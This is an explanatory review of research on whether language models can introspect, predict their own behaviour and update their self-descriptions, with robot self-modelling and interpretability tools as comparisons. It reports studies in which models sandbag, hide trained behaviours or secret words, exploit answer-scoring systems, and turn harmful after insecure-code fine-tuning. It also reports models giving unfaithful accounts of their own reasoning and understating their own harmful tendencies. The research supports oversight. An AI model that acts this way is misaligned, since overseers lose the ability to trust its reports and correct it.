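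The correct answers change as training changes the network, so Geiping read each answer from the same run he used for that training step. This way, the model always learned to report its current state. He also gave less weight to predictable cases, to stop the model from just memorising which expert usually handles "cat".

The main model, which has 8 billion parameters, learned to answer nearly all the kinds of question it was trained on, but not what share of the routing weight the top expert had received. It could also answer questions about words further back in a conversation than those in its training, and the training hardly reduced its general abilities.

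These models could still be working out the answer from the text, since the text largely determines which experts a word will get. One of Geiping's criteria addresses this by requiring the report to change when the state changes but the text does not. Rounding differences make it possible to test this, because when two experts are almost tied, which one is chosen can depend on whether the computer processes one conversation or several at once. The models usually named one of the two tied experts, but could only guess which had been chosen.

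Geiping also forced the router to choose different experts, an intervention the models had never encountered in training. The models identified the new choice more often than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a completely random one. This suggests that their answers depend partly on their actual state and partly on which experts are likely for a given word.

### A more decisive test

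Each of these studies has a control that the others lack, and a better experiment would combine them. Researchers would inject a concept into a current frontier model and end the injection before asking about it, so that the injection could not push the model towards the right word. In other trials they would suggest the same concept through the prompt, make a random change that disturbed the model equally, or do nothing. The model would choose the concept and the cause from shuffled, numbered lists, and a second model would attempt the same task from the text alone.

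If the model reported an injection and named apples in all three kinds of altered trial, it would be able to detect unusual states without identifying their content. This ability could help reveal tampering, but it would not show an overseer what the model was thinking. If the model identified both the concept and the cause, it would have access to the content of its activations and some information about where that content came from. Researchers would then have to find the features that produced the model's report and check whether the model also uses them elsewhere, as Singh and colleagues suggest.

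The same test should include states that arise in ordinary use. Researchers could replace some activations with those from another normal run, rather than add a strong concept vector. They would leave the text unchanged and check whether the model's report changed to match. They should start with models not trained on the task. Ferrara's and Geiping's results show that training can teach a model to report particular facts about its internals, so a trained model's success would not show that models in general can do it.

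## Can a model predict its own answers and abilities?

Researchers can check a model's prediction of its own behaviour by running the model, but a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model has a self-model. Almost any chatbot could predict that it would refuse to help build a bomb, and probably be right, because its training data describes how chatbots behave. Most experiments therefore compare a model's predictions about itself with a second model's predictions about the first.

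### The original experiment

Binder and colleagues introduced this comparison with GPT and Llama models. They recorded a model's answers to many prompts, then trained it to answer hypothetical questions about those answers, such as what the second character of its response would be. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If everything useful was in the training data, both models should have predicted the first model's behaviour about equally well.

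Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o is more capable, but after being trained to predict Llama's behaviour, it was correct only 31.8% of the time.

Llama might simply have been better at memorising facts about itself. To test for memorisation, the researchers further trained a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, changing its answers without giving it new examples of self-prediction. A model relying on memorised facts should have kept predicting its old behaviour. Instead, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. This suggests that the predictions depend partly on whatever currently produces the answers.

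The advantage was narrow. The models failed on long outputs such as stories, and they were no better than outsiders at predicting whether a hint or a user's objection would sway them, which an overseer would want to know. The training also didn't clearly help on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark by Laine and colleagues that tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In one of its tasks, the model is given a situation where two decision rules apply equally well and has to say which one it would use. According to Lindsey, every model Laine and colleagues tested did only slightly better than chance on this task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best models of the time were well below human baselines at recognising their own outputs.

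### The similarity objection

Llama may have predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o did only because the two models differ in training data and design. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation with 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

They used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The difference in log probability shows which sentence a model is more likely to produce:

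D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured the answer "1" over "2". If a model consults its own probabilities to answer, its judgements should follow its own D more closely than the D of a nearly identical model.

For the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and its judgements matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well. A second experiment asked models which of two words should come next. Some prompts were strings of random words, so there was no right answer for the models to agree on. Song and colleagues again found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict.

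This is a better control than the one in the original experiment, but a weaker test of what models can do. A model could answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what it has read about grammar, without using its own probabilities. The models also weren't trained to predict themselves. Lindsey's middle position is that models do predict themselves better than others do, because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't require awareness of how they process information.

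### Positive and negative results since then

Several later studies found that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own internal workings did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same workings, even when the other models were more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. The models' access to their own written reasoning may account for part of the advantage in that study, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning first, had it too.

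Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without any special training predicted themselves better, on average, than other models predicted them. They asked models, for instance, which word would appear at a given position in their response, up to the tenth, and didn't let them write anything out first.

None of these comparisons used near-copies, so similarity could explain much of the advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports that explanations improve as the explainer becomes more similar to the model it explains.

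Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Before any reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its direct answers were. They conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But asking for a prediction may just have made the model process the dilemma more thoroughly. In a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text, which fits that explanation.

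The closest repeat of the original design gave a negative result. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small function, "randomNum(max, min)", in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 runs.

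Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour. The training helped considerably, even with kinds of prompt it had not covered. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on records of both models' behaviour, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The comparison covered only these two small models, so a larger model might still have an advantage in predicting itself.

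### Predictions that would fit any chatbot

An overseer is more likely to ask how often a model would lie under pressure than what the second character of its answer would be. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations to test models' predictions about behaviours such as bias, cheating and breaking rules during agent tasks. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, for each school or university subject, and tested whether the model could predict in which subjects it gave in most. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

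The table gives average correlations with a model's measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
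| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking the model about itself was thus no better than asking it about AI in general. A model's predictions also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

Perhaps there was little to know about any particular model. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to one model:

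Share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that random noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was only 0.04 for how difficult a model finds different subjects, but about 0.97 for how often it breaks rules during agent tasks. Self-predictions of rule-breaking were also weak, but the model saw only the start of each task and had to guess how a long interaction would go.

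The one clear effect of naming the model in the question was that models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behavior, though the data could not exclude a small improvement. These results look much worse than the original ones. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a single pass computes the second letter of a model's answer, so training can teach the model to report it, but no single pass computes how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations.

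### Games that do not ask for a self-report

Chatbots may also describe themselves inaccurately because they have learned stock phrases about themselves. Researchers can't ask animals for self-reports, so they let an animal skip trials when it is unsure. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea into two games and tested models that six developers released between early 2024 and August 2025.

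In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then gets similar hard questions and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's correct answers. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions without a teammate, so he could check whether it passed the teammate the ones it had got wrong.

It could do this by spotting questions that would be hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore measured how strongly earlier correctness correlated with the decision to answer after removing what surface cues could predict. The cues included a question's topic and length and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The highest partial correlation was 0.3.

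A model scores lower on that figure when it is confidently wrong, even if it acts on its confidence. For models whose answer probabilities are available, Ackerman also measured the partial correlation between their earlier uncertainty and their decisions, which reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Surface cues often predicted the decisions as well as or better than either measure, and models sometimes misused these cues. For instance, several models passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet played well enough for the team to score higher than its better member alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

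The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what it would have answered. It sees a question from the earlier test, with a message saying that its answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. The message may be false, and it does not show the old answer. Because models sometimes change their answers for no reason, Ackerman compared this with a neutral message saying that the answer had been lost:

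Score = (changes in the game − changes after the neutral message) / (1 − changes after the neutral message)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

The models could also have done this by guessing, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman found evidence against all three explanations for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on both multiple-choice question sets. When these models changed an answer, they tended to switch to their original second choice. A model could do this by working out its answer and suppressing it. Singh and colleagues count such self-simulation as privileged access, but not necessarily as second-order computation.

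Newer models generally did better in both games, but the two newest, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, did poorly in the Delegate Game. GPT-5 may have detected its own uncertainty but still had a bias against delegating, since OpenAI's models nearly always answered more often than they should have.

### Forecasting success on whole tasks

Someone deciding whether to give an agent a long job needs to know the chance that the whole job will succeed, preferably before it starts, so confidence in a single answer is of limited use.

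In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All of them were overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher odds for the tasks they could do. The researchers then offered each model nine paid contracts in a row. Success earned a dollar and failure cost one, and the model could do about half the tasks. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned from its failures and was accepting about half the contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit. The models made reasonable decisions given their forecasts, but lost money because those forecasts were too high.

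Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident during longer programming tasks. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as a model saw how its work was going. Models that reason before answering forecast no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and a second copy estimated the first copy's chance of success from either the task alone or the finished code.

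| Model | Actual success | Forecast from finished code | AUROC, from task alone | AUROC, from finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help any of the models tell success from failure. It may have made them slightly worse at it, but with only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raised the reviewing model's confidence. In one task, the forecast chance of success was 45% from the task alone and 82% from the finished code, which did not work.

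They also asked for forecasts partway through. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell slightly more on the tasks Claude went on to complete, so the drop probably doesn't show that Claude was noticing trouble. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, although for GPT it lowered the forecasts for good and bad code equally. Anyone with past results could make the same uniform correction without asking the model.

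Later studies found the same overconfidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, but 31% of the attempts succeeded. Confidence predicted the result well only near the end, when stopping early would save little work.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, with two 9-billion-parameter models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models, both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), and Qwen in none.

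Training can improve such forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent state its confidence at every step and rewarded it when that confidence matched the final outcome. In a simulated household, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

Hathidara also asked what the agent had learned. Its confidence might be higher before a success because the task is easy, because the attempt is nearly over or because this particular attempt is going well. To separate these explanations, he compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence predicted which tasks it would fail, but it was much less accurate at predicting which attempts at a given task would fail. Its forecasts could therefore help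 someone decide which tasks to give it, but would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt it.

### Testing a model against its near-copy

A stronger experiment would train two copies of a current frontier model slightly differently, so that they behaved alike on most prompts but not all. On the prompts where they differed, each copy would predict its own behaviour, the other copy's, and that of AI systems in general. An outside model would also predict both copies' behaviour on those prompts, using records of both.

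If each copy predicted its own behaviour better than the other copy did, neither general knowledge of chatbots nor similarity between the copies could easily explain the result. If a copy's predictions fitted both equally well, they would reflect knowledge of that kind of model but not of itself in particular. The prompts should include behaviour that matters to overseers, such as giving in to a user or hiding a mistake, because success at predicting single letters has not carried over to such behaviour.

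To test forecasts about whole tasks, researchers could run each copy 30 times on jobs that it only sometimes completes, and ask it to predict whether it will succeed, once before each attempt and several times during it. Forecasts that only separated hard jobs from easy ones would add little to a record of past results. If a model could predict early that a particular attempt would fail, its developers would have good reason to let it stop and ask for help.

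## Can a system rebuild its picture of itself after it has changed?

A system's correct description of itself can become wrong when the system changes. Developers often update language models, so an overseer needs to know whether a model's account of itself changes when the model does. Roboticists have worked on a similar problem for longer, and their results are easier to judge because researchers can measure a robot's body and compare it with the robot's model of it.

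### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that inferred the shape of its body from its own movements. It had eight motorised joints and tilt sensors. Its software was programmed with the number of limbs, eight, but not with how they fitted together.

The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The software then searched for 15 candidate bodies that would have tilted the same way. Many different bodies could have produced that tilt, so to distinguish between the candidates, the software simulated possible next movements on each one and chose the movement whose predicted results differed most between them.

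Suppose three candidates predict that lifting one leg will tilt the body by 4°, 5° and 6°, and that swinging another leg will tilt it by −10°, 2° and 15°. Lifting the first leg would reveal little, but swinging the second would probably rule out two of the candidates. The robot made the chosen movement, and the software revised the candidates to fit all the data. After 16 movements, the software used the best candidate to search in simulation for a way to walk.

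This procedure found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with seven or eight when the robot chose its movements at random. After the robot lost the lower part of one leg, the software started again from its best earlier model and estimated the leg's length with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 to 5.6 cm for random movements. The robot then used a revised model to find a new gait.

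A robot could also recover by trying gaits until one worked. Bongard told Scientific American that this would be dangerous for a planetary rover, which might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. His robot replaced most of the physical trials with nearly 300,000 simulated ones.

The method got the arrangement of the limbs wrong in more than half the runs, and the robot could not check its model against its actual body. Disagreement among the candidate models was only a rough guide to their error. After the damage, the software could change the limbs' lengths in the model but not their arrangement. This restriction happened to suit the damage it had to find.

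### Learning a body from camera images

Later robots started with fewer assumptions about their bodies. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to predict whether a robot's body would occupy a given point in space. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace, and the robot could use them to detect, locate and recover from damage. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) gave a robot with 12 joints a single outward-facing camera on its body. The robot learned how its body moved without being given a description of its shape, and adapted its behaviour when a component was damaged.

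Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, used one ordinary camera to watch a robot arm with four joints. Earlier work had needed five carefully calibrated depth cameras. The arm moved through its range while the camera took 12,000 small pictures, of which 2,000 were kept for testing. For each picture, the network received the joint angles and predicted the arm's silhouette, one pixel at a time:

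pixel = Σ dₖ × vₖ

Here dₖ is how solidly the arm fills point k along the camera's line of sight, and vₖ is how visible that point is. A point deep inside the arm has a high dₖ but a low vₖ, so it adds little to the predicted silhouette. The network learned the arm's three-dimensional shape from flat images by reducing the difference between predicted and real silhouettes. The arm could then plan a path around obstacles or trace a spiral without engineers writing equations for its movement.

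To simulate damage, the researchers replaced one link with a bent one. The camera images no longer matched the predictions, which showed that something was wrong. Retraining on pictures taken after the damage made the predictions match the images again. They tried this with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new pictures. The newer method can represent shapes that nobody listed in advance, but even 100 pictures is far more than the 16 movements Bongard's robot made. The test conditions were also simple, with a painted arm in front of a plain background.

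These robots already had information identifying which body in the picture was theirs. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a way for a humanoid robot to find its own body among several others by sending a command to its motors and looking for the body that moves.

A robot can also adapt to damage without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with methods that adjust the robot's control rules directly. Those methods can work very well on a well-defined task, but they give the robot no model of its body. New behaviour is therefore not evidence of a new self-model, in robots or in language models.

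### Habits that bring their own descriptions

Developers often change a language model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a habit but never described it, then asked the models about themselves in conversations that contained no examples. The models could often describe what they had learned to do.

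*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three experiments with open-weight models. One model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. The researchers then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety. Another learned to write insecure code and had to say how secure its code was. In the third experiment, models learned to steer a conversation so that the other person said a secret word, such as "ring", and later had to identify or define that word. With the larger of two fine-tuning methods, the answers matched the trained habit 100% of the time for gambling, 82% for code and about 70% for the secret words.

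The fine-tuning examples contained no sentences about the models themselves, so the models could not have been repeating one. But a simpler mechanism than self-examination may explain the answers. Bozoukov and colleagues added a single constant vector to the original model's activations, much as in concept injection, and this reproduced the self-descriptions about as well as fine-tuning one layer did. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) had already found the same effect for the gambling habit. A constant push towards risk could make a model choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the model representing its own pattern of choices.

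The vectors for gambling and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions. When the researchers used one habit's vector in the other habit's experiment, only 10–22% of the answers matched the habit in question. Each habit seems to have come with its own description, which is some evidence against a general self-model that every round of training updates.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

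A general push towards risk can't easily explain a report that contains hundreds of separate numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. This was an earlier version of the experiment with Gregor Samsa's washing machine. Each character weighed five attributes, and the researchers drew each weight at random between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher score:

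score = Σ wᵢ × xᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is how much of it the option has, on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and high ceilings −40. A flat with 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceilings scores 72 − 32 = 40. A darker flat with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth takes the first one.

The models saw 50 choices per character but never saw the weights. The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights that guided the choices.

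| Model | Before learning the preferences | After learning them | After practice at reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The low figures in the first column show that common sense about flats was little help. For practice, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the improvement cannot come from memorising the weights they were given. The best human result the researchers cite for a similar task is about 0.80.

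Practice also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had no trained preferences, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. But that result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models' choices for those characters relied on general ideas about what such a person would like, and another model might have predicted the same weights.

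Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly without introspection. The later washing-machine study found that the models use some of the same parts of the network to make choices and to describe them accurately, which makes it less likely that they store a wholly separate description. The study does not show that a description would stay accurate if later training changed the choices.

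### Describing the model it used to be

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained models to answer questions about their internal workings as well as their choices. There were three kinds of question: what sort of text activates a particular internal feature, how replacing some activations would change the model's output, and how removing a hint from the prompt would change it. The researchers found the correct answers by experiment, for example by removing the hint and running the model again.

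After training, Qwen3-8B predicted exactly how a hint would affect its own answers in 83% of cases. A Llama model trained on the same cases scored 58%, and Qwen3-8B without the training scored 9%. For predicting the effect of replacing activations, the scores were 64%, 54% and 5%. When describing features, a model reached most of its final score with less than 1% of the training data.

Another model can share this advantage. Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, probably because their activations are similar. The researchers also wanted to explain existing models, so they trained only the model giving the explanations and scored each explanation against the fixed original. The trained Qwen3-8B was therefore describing the version of itself from before this training.

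Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed what they did. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections and learns to report that rate. If the training raises the real rate to 40%, the report is out of date. Developers could measure the new rate and train again, but that might change the behaviour again. They need a fixed point, where teaching the model its rate leaves the rate unchanged.

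Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can only store such a rate as a fact. A stored fact would need replacing whenever the behaviour changed, but a report connected to something the network computes in a single pass, such as the next word, could update automatically. This would explain why, in Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's predictions of short answers moved towards its new behaviour after further training.

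### When training reverses a habit

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) ran the closest test of whether a model updates its picture of itself, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code, which made the models harmful well beyond trivia and code. They then tried to undo the change by training the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves on qualities such as honesty and harmlessness.

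The table gives averages across the three sizes, where 0 is harmless and 1 is most harmful.

| Training and measure | Original | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: replies | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rating | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: replies | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rating | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings moved in the right direction both times, although the models saw no examples of their own replies. For the full-size GPT-4.1 trained on trivia, the replies also returned almost to normal, from 0.80 to 0.18. In the smaller models, the self-ratings recovered, but the replies were still much more harmful than before. An overseer who relied on those ratings would have thought the repair was nearly complete.

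The scoring may exaggerate this gap. Vaugrante and colleagues asked for ten replies to each prompt and counted only the most harmful one. A model that replied harmfully one time in ten would do so at least once in ten tries for 65% of prompts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), yet it could fairly call itself mostly harmless. The self-ratings may also be a product of the harmful training rather than a judgement about it, because a model that has learned to sound like a villain will probably describe itself as one.

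### Finding changes that nobody described

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single add-on, a small set of extra parameters, to make altered versions of a model describe their own habits. They trained it on many versions, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then attached it to versions they had not used in training, including 56 that other researchers had trained to hide a worrying behaviour.

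The add-on produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. An automated investigator using it identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool. Another model had learned 52 ways of exploiting the system that scored its answers. The add-on revealed 16 of them, but never the goal that connected them. Without an add-on, Qwen3 models of three sizes described their habits less than 10% of the time when asked general questions.

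This is better evidence of updating than a report trained separately for each model, because the same add-on gave different descriptions when attached to differently altered models. Even a single constant vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions in one model, so that model probably already contained much of the information. But the add-on often falsely reported habits that had appeared in its own training. It described sandbagging in 33% of its answers about two models that sandbagged, but also in 15.8% of its answers about models that did not. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the add-on produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

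Developers would most like models to report the unplanned side effects of fine-tuning. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured whether each of 213 publicly available fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Gemma models had become safer, riskier or neither in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then asked the models which way they had changed.

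On models and categories new to the add-ons, the unaided Qwen models were right 22% of the time and the unaided Gemma models 32%, while guessing would score 33%. An add-on that processed the effects of fine-tuning separately from the original network raised these figures to 56% and 52%. Always giving the most common answer from training would have scored 48% and 51%, so the gain over that baseline was modest for Qwen and negligible for Gemma. The design does address the difficulty that a fine-tuned model normally has no copy of its old parameters to compare with the new ones, whereas a damaged robot still has its old body model and can test it against new sensor readings.

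### What the robots do that language models have not been shown to do

None of these experiments shows a language model discovering on its own that training has changed it, choosing tests to find out how, and using the results to compensate. Bongard's robot chose its own tests and used its revised self-model to walk again. In the language-model studies, researchers made or measured the change and asked the questions, and no model had to use its new self-description for anything.

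The comparison is somewhat unfair to language models. A robot arm with four joints can change in far fewer ways than a language model can, and engineers specified what kind of model the robots' software should build. The robots also did not need privileged access, since an outsider with the camera images and joint angles could have built the same body model. A language model could likewise rebuild its self-model from records of its behaviour.

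So far, language models have not used such records especially well. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured behaviour in some situations and asked them to predict their behaviour in others. The predictions correlated with the real behaviour at only 0.19, compared with 0.28 for another model given the same records. In Barkan and colleagues' contract game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved more like the robots, accepting fewer jobs after it had failed at some. But it was correcting an estimate that had been too high from the start, and the model itself had not changed.

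### Changing a model without telling it

In a better test, researchers would give a current frontier model a long series of varied tasks and secretly change one of its abilities or habits partway through, for example by training it further so that it became worse at reading tables. The model would have its earlier results, a way to run test questions on itself and a colleague it could pass work to. Researchers would record whether it noticed the change, which tests it chose and whether it began passing on the tasks it could no longer do. An unchanged copy would do the same tasks to show how often the model raised false alarms, and an outside model would receive the same records.

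To test whether a model updates its description of itself or repeats a stored one, researchers could train it to report a habit accurately, then change the habit several times without further training on reports. They would reverse the habit in some cases and weaken it by different amounts in others, then compare each report with the model's typical behaviour, not its worst reply. They would also ask the model to describe an unchanged copy of itself. If both descriptions changed together, the training had probably shifted the model's answers in general. If only the self-description changed, and by the right amount each time, that would be strong evidence of updating. The new description would be a self-model in the robots' sense if the model also used it to plan its work.

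## Can outside tools read what a model leaves unsaid?

A model may keep describing itself as it was before it changed, or it may give a false description to conceal something. Researchers with access to the network can avoid both problems by measuring its activations instead of asking it questions.

The case for using outside tools is strong because activations often contain information that the text leaves out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of an open-weight model to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Probes identified each copy's word from its activations almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else, although they may have relied on other traces of the copy's training. Researchers can also record every number in the network, rerun a prompt as often as they like and change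 any value to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. These measurements don't depend on the model being candid, since the secret word remained in the copies' activations even though they had been trained to keep it out of their replies.

The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret because they come without labels. A probe, like those used to estimate confidence, measures only what it was trained to measure, and an overseer often doesn't know what to look for. Researchers have therefore built tools that provide a wider range of information.

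### Tracing an answer through the network

An attribution graph shows which internal features led to an answer and how they affected one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. It is made of 30 million features that often respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls the result a replacement model. For each prompt, it copies the original model's attention patterns and adds terms to correct the features' errors.

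The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also tested it on the original model. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The best-known graph shows how Claude adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. A parallel route handles the last digits, using a memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned the two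 skills separately, developing whatever circuits gave correct sums in training and learning to explain addition by imitating what people write about arithmetic.

A graph can also expose reasoning that starts from the desired answer. In one prompt, the user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the result was 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. Its written working gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that Claude had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match.

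Another graph helped explain why Claude confidently credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he had not written. Some of Claude's features push it to decline questions by default, but features for familiar names suppress those features. Claude had apparently recognised Karpathy's name and so answered, even though it did not know the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these graphs show only a small part of what the model did. The graphs also don't explain attention, so they can't show why Claude attended to the user's suggested answer. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia.

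### Asking a second model about the activations

Graphs need skilled people to label and group the features. An activation oracle is easier to use. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the secret word?" Karvonen and others introduced the name in 2025. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) describe how the tool works and how much to trust its answers.

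Researchers first run the target model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, for example at the last ten tokens. They then give the oracle a question with ten placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, they add the direction of the target's activation to the oracle's own activation:

r′ = r + s × |r| × h / |h|

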